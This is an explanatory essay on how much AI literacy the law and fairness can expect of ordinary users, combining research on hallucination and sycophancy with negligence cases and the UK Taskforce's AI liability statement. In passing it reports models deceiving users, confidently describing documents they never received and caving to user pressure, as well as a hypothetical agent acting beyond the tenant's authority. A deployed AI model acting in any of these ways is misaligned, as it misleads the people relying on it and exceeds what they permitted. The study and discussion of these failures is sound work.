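# What level of AI literacy can reasonably be expected of ordinary users

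## What is AI literacy, and how does generative AI fail?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use artificial intelligence, judge its output and recognise its limits. Education researchers proposed it as a goal for schools and courses, and it has since entered arguments about blame. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images, code or actions in response to a request, sometimes produces falsehoods. When somebody loses money or a legal right because of one, people often reply that the user should have known the software makes mistakes. Whether that is fair depends on what a person without training can reasonably know and do.

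A tenant in Cardiff gets a letter from her landlord telling her to leave, and she asks a chatbot how long she has. It gives her a number of weeks, the name of a statute and calmly worded advice on next steps, all of it correct for England. Wales has its own housing law, so she is now working to the wrong deadline. To avoid this, she would have had to know that chatbots make mistakes, and that mistakes are likely with local or recently changed rules. She would also have had to know that Welsh housing law differs from English, and where to find the right rule in time to use it. Those last two things are knowledge about housing, which no course on AI would have taught her.

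The tenant is invented, but her problem is documented. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current.

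### Why fluent text can be false

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The developer (the company that builds the model or the product) first fits the model to an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A second stage, post-training, shifts the probabilities towards answers that people find useful. To answer a question, the software calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given the question and the answer so far. It picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Many products also fetch web pages and add them to the question, but the answer is still generated the same way.

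That basic loop does not check the finished sentence against the world. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a legal letter recur millions of times in the training text, and models reproduce them almost perfectly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning false content that a generative AI system presents as fact.

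The paper's explanation is statistical. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from false ones, and the authors turn that into an inequality:

error rate of the output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is small after pretraining. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the middle term is close to zero. A model with no information about the person misclassifies dates as true or false about half the time. The right-hand side is then close to 1, so almost every date the model produces is wrong. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the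 text contains no errors.

False answers are still not inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues say models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than a blank. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p) on average, which would beat a blank only when p was above one half.

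In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason why pretraining should make models invent books and articles, the most notorious kind of hallucination, since references tend to appear more than once in training text. Developers could therefore hope to fix this fault. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask, so it is little help to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

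### The failures a user may meet

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "failure mode" for a recurring pattern of breakdown that contributes to harm. Its list includes failures of design, development and release that no user could observe. Six other failure modes appear in what the user reads or what the software does.

Generative AI's best-known failure is making things up. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong, and the years were wrong too.

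A real source with a false description is harder to catch than an invented source. One legal example is "misgrounding", which *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes as using authentic case law to support rulings the cases do not contain. A tenant who looks up a cited case by name will find it, and may reasonably stop there. To discover the error, she would have to read the judgment and understand what it decided.

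Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A model may give an exact date, such as "30 September", with no basis for it, where a person who was unsure would tend to say "sometime in autumn". Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites a test in which OpenAI deleted the images that a set of questions referred to. OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025, still answered 86.7% of the questions. If a user tries to upload a tenancy agreement and the upload fails without warning, the model could still produce a confident summary of it.

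Generative AI can also agree with the user's own mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. A tenant who writes "the notice is invalid because he didn't sign it, isn't it?" may get a yes because of how she phrased the question. One cause is that post-training often relies on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. How serious the problem remains depends on the test. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had largely disappeared. But sycophancy still appears in longer arguments. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on an experiment in which researchers repeated one false statement throughout a conversation, for instance that a square has five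 sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, a difference of about 150 times between products that look much alike to a consumer.

*SPINE* (2026) studied which kinds of argument make models give in under sustained pressure. Models gave in after 44.3% of turns that used a fallacious appeal to emotion, compared with 21.6% of turns with no fallacy. This is a problem for a frightened tenant, who is likely to write emotionally without meaning it as a tactic. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, it usually still contained the correct position even when the answer gave in.

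Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is an unreliable check because the second answer comes from the same process as the first. Asking about its general reliability is no more helpful. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all the models' self-ratings fell towards the knowledgeable and competent end of the scale. Queen and Zou found that models' bias towards their own output when acting as judges had grown stronger. Repeating a question in a fresh conversation can reveal conflicting answers (like the three birthdays), which are a warning, but matching answers are only weak evidence of accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

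The last failure involves AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by sending messages, editing files or buying things. An agent told to "deal with" the landlord's email might accept the notice in the tenant's name. That example is hypothetical, but such systems have misbehaved in practice. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) relays the company's disclosure of further incidents and its statement that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Unlike a false answer, an unwanted action can cause harm before the user has read anything, which matters when assigning blame.

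### Reliability in late 2026

Errors are much rarer than they were. In 2023, 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, though some models still do. Of their 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The expired group includes miscounted letters and failed arithmetic, which taught many people to distrust chatbots. Hallucination in niche subjects has only weakened, and a Welsh tenancy rule is fairly niche.

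Rare errors still add up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, even though authors and editors have professional reasons to check.

Headline error rates are easy to misread. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law and health, the most accurate model answered 68% of the questions correctly, and the lowest "hallucination rate" was 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 4 wrong and declines the other 36, its hallucination rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. A user who has just received an answer needs to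 know the share of given answers that are wrong, which in this example is 4 out of 64, or about 6%. The test also leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models should do better on everyday questions, though not perfectly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

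As errors become rarer, casual checking is less likely to catch any. Suppose a user looks up five citations from a long list. If 55% of the list is fake, the chance that all five are genuine is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. If 2% is fake, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A careful person could run that second check every week and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### What the frameworks ask of users

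An often-cited definition from Long and Magerko (2020), which predates ChatGPT, treats AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home and at work. *Generative AI Literacy* (Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez, 2024) adapts the idea to systems that produce new content and names twelve competencies. The first three are basic AI literacy, knowing how generative models work, and knowing what the tools can and cannot do. The next five are using the tools, detecting AI-generated content, assessing output, prompting, and programming and fine-tuning models. The last four are knowing the contexts of use, knowing the ethical implications, knowing the legal aspects, and continuing to learn. The paper acknowledges that most users neither have nor need the programming skills.

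Zhang and Magerko (2025), in *Generative AI Literacy*, drew up twelve guidelines for people without a technical background. In their earlier list, Annapureddy and colleagues wanted users to know that a generative model is statistical and differs fundamentally from a search engine, but Zhang and Magerko deliberately left out technical workings because they thought such information was unlikely to improve anyone's practical use. The tenant's case suggests a middle position. She doesn't need probability theory, but it would help her to know that the software composed her answer rather than looking it up in a register of Welsh law.

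Both frameworks are designs for teaching. They were built from existing literature, without testing whether people who have these competencies come to less harm. Neither sets a minimum level, and Zhang and Magerko expect different groups to need different levels. Because the frameworks list everything it would be good to know, they are a weak basis for judging what a particular user ought to have known.

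The frameworks do help to separate three things that people conflate when they say "you should have known". One sentence under the chat box can convey that AI makes mistakes. Knowing when it makes them takes either a sense of where it is unreliable (rare facts, local rules, recent changes) or enough knowledge of the subject to notice that something is wrong. Being able to check takes time, access to a trustworthy source and the skill to understand it. Annapureddy and colleagues list knowledge of limits third and the ability to assess output sixth, and a person can easily have one without the other.

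Zhang and Magerko cite a rule from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency, that using ChatGPT is unsafe if correctness is critical and you cannot verify the output. The rule is good, easy to remember, and meant to require only knowledge that is easy to acquire. But it assumes that users can tell whether they are able to verify an answer, and a tenant who finds the cited statute online may believe that she has verified the chatbot's answer when she has only confirmed that the statute exists. The rule also offers no guidance on whom to ask instead.

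### What "expected" means, and of whom

In its predictive sense, "expected" refers to what users actually know and do, which surveys and experiments can measure. In its legal sense, it refers to the level of caution a court requires (the standard of care), or to what a court treats a person as having known because they should have known it (constructive knowledge). In its moral sense, it concerns what it is fair to blame someone for. The answers can differ for the same situation. Most tenants may never check a chatbot's answer, but a court may still hold a tenant to a deadline because deadlines protect other people too. Whether she deserves blame for missing it depends on what she could have found out and how difficult that would have been.

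The answers also vary with the user. A professional, such as a lawyer or a doctor, uses AI within a field they have trained in, owes duties to clients or patients, and usually has the means to check the output. A self-represented litigant has to meet a court's formal demands without a lawyer or legal training. A consumer asks about a personal matter, such as a rash, a refund or a notice to leave, and usually bears the loss themselves if the answer is wrong.

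An ordinary user here means someone without professional training in AI or in the subject they are asking about. This includes most consumers and most self-represented litigants, as well as a surgeon who asks about an eviction notice, since surgical training doesn't help with housing law. People can also move between these groups. If the landlord goes to court and the tenant in Cardiff files her own defence, she becomes a self-represented litigant, but she is using the same chatbot and knows no more about it than before.

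## How does negligence law decide what a person should have known?

Negligence is the part of private law that deals with carelessness. Someone who carelessly injures another person or damages their property may have to pay for it, and someone who carelessly adds to their own loss may recover less. In both cases, a judge can hold against them facts they should have known, which is called constructive knowledge. Judges developed these rules in disputes over haystacks, learner drivers and tugboats, and have so far applied them to AI in very few cases.

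Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can remove the chimney breast in his half of a semi-detached house without propping up the masonry above, and gets a confident yes. He removes it, and the shared chimney stack falls through his neighbour's roof. To win compensation, the neighbour must prove the four elements listed in *AI liability*, a guide to English law by the law firm A&O Shearman: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a loss caused by the breach, and sufficient foreseeability of that loss.

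A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards a particular person or group. Anyone doing building work owes one to the people next door, so the duty is easy to establish in that case. It is harder to establish when the defendant is a company several contracts away from the person harmed.

The man breached his duty if he took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in his place. Most arguments about what he should have known belong to this step.

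Causation usually means that the harm would not have happened if the person had been careful. A user's failure to check a chatbot's answer therefore counts only if checking would have revealed the error. Suppose a tenant never looks up a statute that a chatbot cites. If the statute exists, and she could not have seen from reading it that the chatbot had misdescribed it, her failure to look it up did not cause her harm.

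The loss must also be of a foreseeable kind, although the exact way it happens need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the man with the chimney cannot avoid liability by proving that this particular wrong answer was unexpected, because falling masonry is a foreseeable danger of removing a chimney breast.

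People who rely on a bad AI answer probably hurt themselves more often than they hurt others. If they sue, the defendant can plead contributory negligence, meaning that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. The court then judges the claimant's conduct by the same reasonable person standard.

### The reasonable person

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and should not suffer for the misfortune of not being very clever. The judges rejected this argument and required the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's own intelligence would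 vary like the length of each person's foot.

Lawyers call this an objective standard. The man with the chimney may have sincerely believed the chatbot, but that helps him only if a sensible person would have believed it too. Courts compare children with other children of the same age, but they make few allowances for adults who are slow, anxious or new to something.

*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) shows how little allowance negligence law can make for inexperience. Mrs Weston, a learner driver on her third lesson, failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking her instructor's kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, though it halved the instructor's damages because he shared control of the car. Lord Denning accepted that she was doing her best but said that her "incompetent best" was not good enough. He also relied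 on the fact that drivers must carry insurance, so the loss would not fall on a learner's savings. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer may have no such cover, which is a reason for caution in applying the case to AI users.

*Nettleship* also does not require every beginner to perform like a professional. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that later came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The court compared the householder with a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job of that sort, rather than with a tradesman working under contract, and found him not liable. The judges added that some work is so specialised and dangerous that a reasonable householder would call in an expert.

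In both cases, the standard depends on the activity. The man with the chimney was doing structural demolition, and a reasonable householder would have asked a builder or an engineer before starting. His neighbour can win without proving what the public knows about AI, because relying on a stranger's advice would have been just as careless.

Courts compare professionals with their peers. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

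Ordinary users have no professional body whose practice could set a standard for them. The nearest equivalent is what most people do, but courts can find even a common practice negligent, as an American case shows. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges along the east coast sailed into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Radio bulletins had forecast the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in taking up a new device.

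A chatbot user cannot win simply by proving that nobody checks the answers. But the precaution in Hand's case was a radio set, which was cheap, already on sale and effective. Anyone arguing that all users are careless has to identify a comparable precaution, and a layperson with a question about Welsh tenancy law may not have one.

### When ignorance stops being an excuse

What a reasonable person knows changes over time. In 1947 two men went into a British hospital for minor operations and came out paralysed. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew that this could happen until a few years later. The men lost their case, *Roe v Minister of Health*, in the Court of Appeal in 1954. Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that made the same mistake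 after the discovery could not have argued that the danger was unknown.

Judges sometimes have to decide when a change in what people should have known took place. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers sued over deafness caused by decades of noise. Everyone in the trade had long known that shipyards made people deaf, but the judge held the employers liable only for damage after 1963, when the government published the pamphlet *Noise and the Worker*. From then on, a reasonable employer would have known that the problem had a remedy and where to get advice about it.

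The shipyard case is a useful guide to generative AI because general awareness of a danger was not enough there. The employers also needed to know what to do about it, from a source they could fairly have been expected to follow. Lawyers now meet that test for invented legal citations, because the problem has been publicised for years and they know how to look up a case. Most chatbot users have probably heard that AI makes mistakes, and a court could find that they should have known that much. It would be a much bigger step to find that they should have known a chatbot may give English housing law to somebody in Wales.

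Common knowledge can also go out of date, as Queen and Zou found when they retested older findings about language models. A person who learned in 2023 that chatbots cannot do arithmetic was right at the time, but may be wrong to still distrust their sums. The noise pamphlet did not go out of date, because noise still damages ears in the same way.

### Weighing the cost of a check

Knowing about a risk does not oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. Hand put the balance into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, as he had been for 21 hours. Hand wrote that a precaution is required when

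B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. The carelessness in question was that of the barge's owner, who was claiming compensation for the barge. The formula therefore began as a test of how well people look after their own interests, which is the usual question about someone who trusts a chatbot.

In an invented example, someone uses a chatbot to draft a court document with ten citations. Checking all ten costs $300 and catches every false one. If any false citations get through, the penalties and wasted work cost $10,000 in total, however many there are. Each citation has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are genuine is 0.97¹⁰, or about 73.7%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 26.3%. The expected loss without the check is therefore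 about $2,630, far more than the $300 it costs, so the check is required.

If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.1% per citation, the chance of at least one error falls to about 1% and the expected loss to about $100, so the same check is no longer required. The check is required only when the error rate is above about 0.3% per citation.

Suppose a person without a legal database would have to pay a lawyer $3,000 to check the citations. That burden exceeds the expected loss of $2,630, even at the 3% error rate. Suppose also that two afternoons with free websites would cost $400 in lost wages and catch half of the false citations. The chance of an error getting through would fall from 26% to 14%, reducing the expected loss by about $1,220. That is more than the $400 cost, so this partial check would be required. The person could also leave the citations out, though that would weaken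 the argument.

At the other extreme, two friends bet $5 on the year a film came out and use a chatbot to settle it. If the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss is 15 cents, while a minute spent checking is worth about 30 cents to someone who values their time at $20 an hour.

| Situation | Cost of the check | Expected loss it avoids | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten citations, 3% error rate, legal database | $300 | $2,630 | Yes |
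| Ten citations, 0.1% error rate, legal database | $300 | $100 | No |
| Ten citations, 3% error rate, hired lawyer | $3,000 | $2,630 | No |
| Ten citations, 3% error rate, free websites | $400 | $1,220 | Yes |
| A $5 bet, 3% error rate | $0.30 | $0.15 | No |

The person in every row knows equally well that AI makes mistakes. The rows differ in how often it makes them, how much harm an error would do, and how much of a burden checking would be for that particular user. Whether the user should have known that AI makes mistakes is therefore only a small part of the calculation.

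Courts and users rarely have figures like these. When errors are rare, users' own spot checks can easily miss them. Developers can calculate error rates over millions of answers, so they are much better placed to estimate P than the users whose care the formula is supposed to measure.

The formula also counts $300 as the same burden for everyone, although it is a nuisance to a company and a month's food to some tenants. Losing a home or one's health has no agreed price. The formula also ignores who bears the losses, though often one person saves the money and another takes the risk. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula, and some have refused to let cost excuse a serious danger to others. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid thought the risk too small to make the club liable. But he said that if cricket could not be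 played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

### The Taskforce's Legal Statement

The fullest attempt to apply these principles to AI in England is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, wrote the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which concerns harm that nobody intended.

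The Statement is not binding, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It may still carry weight, because English judges have directly adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. The Statement describes the law as it stands. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be".

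The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". It expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies that build and supply AI, and negligence to govern most of the rest. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that there is "no conceptual reason" why the ordinary principles of negligence cannot apply.

Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm to others. The man with the chimney would have been no better off if he had asked an AI.

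Professionals get much more detailed treatment. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty whether reading a scan with AI or with the naked eye, and the comparison is still with a reasonable body of the profession. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists the ways in which a lawyer could fall short:

- using a system without investigating or testing it;
- not understanding it well enough to explain its use to the client;
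- not telling the client about it;
- putting confidential material into an insecure product;
- failing to review what it produces.

Telling the client about the AI does not excuse using it carelessly. Professional bodies' requirements are a separate matter, but the Taskforce expects courts to look at those bodies' guidance.

A professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's examples include a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a cancer, and a solicitor who never advises a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a huge volume of documents. This resembles Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, except that the Taskforce would ask what competent members of the profession do, while Hand was willing to find the usual practice of a whole trade negligent.

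A developer's liability depends on how specialised its product is. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many possible uses. If a criminal misuses the model, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to stop misuse that it could and should have stopped. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage.

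Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes at length a section on contributory negligence that the drafters added after a public consultation. A court may reduce the damages of someone who was partly at fault, but not to nothing. The reduction depends on how serious the fault was and how much it contributed to the harm. A user could be partly at fault for ignoring the instructions and warnings supplied with a system, or for failing to step in when errors first appear. The Taskforce thinks a court is less likely to find fault with non-commercial users than with commercial ones.

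Non-commercial users can still be found partly at fault. In the Taskforce's example, which Stevens & Bolton reproduce, an AI system suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A user who knows of the likely hazard drives across anyway, then claims the cost of recovering the stuck vehicle. The Taskforce thinks a finding of contributory negligence would be appropriate.

This driver knows the sand is soft, so how much they know about AI hardly matters. Following a paper map across the same beach would be just as foolish. The example doesn't address the harder case of a first-time visitor who doesn't know this about the sand.

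The Taskforce's general wording is broader than its example. It would find contributory negligence appropriate where it is "obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious". Taken literally, this covers the tenant in Cardiff, since losing a home is obviously serious, even though nothing in the answer suggested that it was wrong. The example supports a narrower reading that excludes her because she knew of no hazard. This reading is more convincing because it fits the Taskforce's milder view of non-commercial users and Hand's formula, under which a large loss calls for a precaution only if the loss is likely enough and the precaution is not too burdensome.

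That argument might never arise in the tenant's case, because contributory negligence only reduces damages that somebody else owes. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce considers it unlikely that a court would treat a developer as "making a statement" to the users of its chatbot, so one of her more obvious claims would probably fail. If no other claim succeeds, she bears the whole loss, even though no court has decided that she was careless.

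### Errors that care could not have prevented

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) was much less confident that negligence law could cope with AI. Most legal writing on AI at the time was about self-driving cars and their manufacturers, but Selbst looked at people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors, financial advisers and security staff. The argument rests on a premise common to every theory of negligence, that nobody is liable for harm that more care could not have prevented.

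Some AI systems copy a human skill, so people can supervise them. If a car's vision system fails to recognise a bus, anyone watching can see the mistake. People buy other systems because they look for patterns that no person could find. When one of these reports a rare disease that the doctor did not detect, the doctor has no principled way to decide whether to accept the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the first evidence may be harm to the patient.

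Any carelessness must then lie in the earlier decision to use the system. Selbst argues that if that decision was reasonable, a court cannot blame the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect, because that would turn negligence into strict liability, which is liability without fault. But if the doctor is not liable, the patient may get nothing. Selbst thinks users should remain responsible for the tools they choose, and worries that AI might reduce the number of injuries while taking away the remaining victims' means of redress.

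The citation example produces the same result. Suppose 100,000 people each use the model with the 0.1% error rate to prepare a document with ten citations, then file it without checking them. About 1,000 of the documents will contain a false citation, at a total cost of about $10 million. Checking all the documents would have cost $30 million, so under Hand's formula none of the users was careless. If the people they were suing bear some of the $10 million, they cannot recover it from the users in negligence.

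One of two solutions Selbst considered is for developers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect. In one study, a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because such patients had received faster treatment. A doctor who could see that link would know to overrule the rating. But inspection helps only when the error conflicts with something the doctor already understands. A doctor who saw a strange link between pneumonia and skin cancer would not know whether to trust it.

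The other possible solution is to catalogue what AI systems get wrong. Mysterious errors may then become known patterns, and avoiding them may become part of reasonable care. Selbst thought that corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development could prevent this from happening in time.

Invented citations are now a notorious error that is easy to understand and easy to check, so Selbst's argument is little help to a lawyer who files one. It helps ordinary users much more. Selbst was concerned with errors that no human could detect, but a court has to consider what a reasonable person in the user's position could detect. A housing lawyer who read the tenant's answer would see at once that it described English law, but the tenant has little more chance of spotting the error than the doctor has with the inexplicable diagnosis.

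The Taskforce would reply that AI poses no greater difficulty than earlier technologies the courts have dealt with. That may well be true, and the Taskforce is confident that judges can decide cases using existing rules, but Selbst was worried about who would be left with the loss. As Mandagere reports, the Taskforce itself accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure genuinely difficult to predict. If the user also took reasonable care, existing law is clear that the injured person goes without compensation.

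Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a general-purpose model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

### What the user of an agent can foresee

A user of an AI agent sets only the goal, and the software chooses the steps. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) notes that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift", and considers the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings enough for pure tool use. If the tenant tells an agent to "deal with" her landlord's email and the agent accepts the notice in her name, her case looks most like drift.

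Whether a court calls such a harm foreseeable depends heavily on how it describes the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. The injured resident will say that an agent controlling a stove might obviously cause a fire, while the developer will describe the exact chain of events and say that nobody could have predicted it. Abungu sides with the resident, because developers choose to build systems that are powerful but hard to predict and should not benefit from that unpredictability. The paper proposes that American courts treat broad categories of physical injury by agents as foreseeable when deciding whether a developer owed a duty.

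Describing harm broadly makes it easier to sue developers, but it could also make it easier to sue users. Abungu cites the scholar Maarten Herbosch for the view that liability is possible if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer "or user". Anyone who has heard that agents make mistakes can foresee, in general terms, that an agent with access to email might send a damaging message. If that were enough, a consumer would be liable for almost anything an agent did. Abungu's justification does not support such broad liability for consumers, because they made none of the design choices.

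The Taskforce also prefers a broad description. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable. It compares the system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. But according to A&O Shearman, it also concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. Yao and Abungu see the problem in these same systems.

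Since 1 January 2026, a California statute called AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the system itself to escape liability, the trade publication PYMNTS reports. The statute applies to users as well as companies, but defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes further in criminal law. It proposes making users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks" when an agent commits a crime, even though users cannot predict what the agent will do. Liability would then depend on which risks count as common knowledge. Few of the risks of agents could fairly qualify yet, because most people have used agents only briefly, if at all.

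It would be fairer to judge users on whether they could control an agent than on whether they could predict its behaviour. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) suggests that courts ask, among other things, whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in the use at hand, and whether a human can override it. A consumer can often answer both questions without knowing how an agent works. The tenant knows that she could lose the flat over a reply to her landlord. If the agent has a setting that makes it ask before sending anything, using it takes her a few seconds, and Hand's formula would almost certainly require her to do so. That assumes she knows the setting exists, and the developer decides whether it is on by default or hidden in a menu.

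## What do professional bodies require their members to understand?

Courts deciding whether a professional was careless look at guidance from the profession's own body. Since 2024, many of these bodies have set out what their members must know about AI. Ordinary users have no such body, but the guidance still helps in judging what to expect of them, because it shows how much knowledge of AI seems reasonable to demand of people who have long training, are paid for their time and can lose their licence.

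### What a bar ethics opinion is

American lawyers work under rules of conduct that vary from state to state. According to Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, these rules are often similar to the Model Rules written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. A lawyer who breaks the state's rules can face a reprimand, suspension or the loss of their licence.

The rules are broad. They require "competent representation", for instance, but leave open what that means for a lawyer who uses a chatbot. A bar association's ethics committee answers such questions in an ethics opinion, which applies the existing rules to a type of situation. The opinion does not bind courts or disciplinary panels, but they may find it persuasive. A lawyer who followed it is in a strong position if a client complains, while one who ignored it will struggle to argue that nobody could have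 known about the problem.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in July 2024. It begins with the duty of competence. Since 2012, a comment on the competence rule has said that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

The committee wrote that lawyers "need not become GAI [generative AI] experts", but they must have a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific technology they use can and cannot do. Knowing that chatbots in general make mistakes would therefore not be enough. A lawyer who uses a legal research product, for example, should probably know whether it only retrieves cases from a database or can also produce citations that don't come from one.

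Lawyers can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on someone else's expertise. A sole practitioner, for example, could ask a technically minded colleague or hire a consultant. Lawyers also have to keep their understanding up to date, and the committee suggests reading about AI tools for lawyers, attending courses and consulting people who are proficient. This advice is sensible because, as Queen and Zou found, many published findings about language models no longer hold for newer ones.

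The committee describes the risk that a tool's training data may be limited, outdated or biased, and that the tool may combine accurate information into a false statement or produce something entirely made up. An interested member of the public could learn about these risks in an afternoon.

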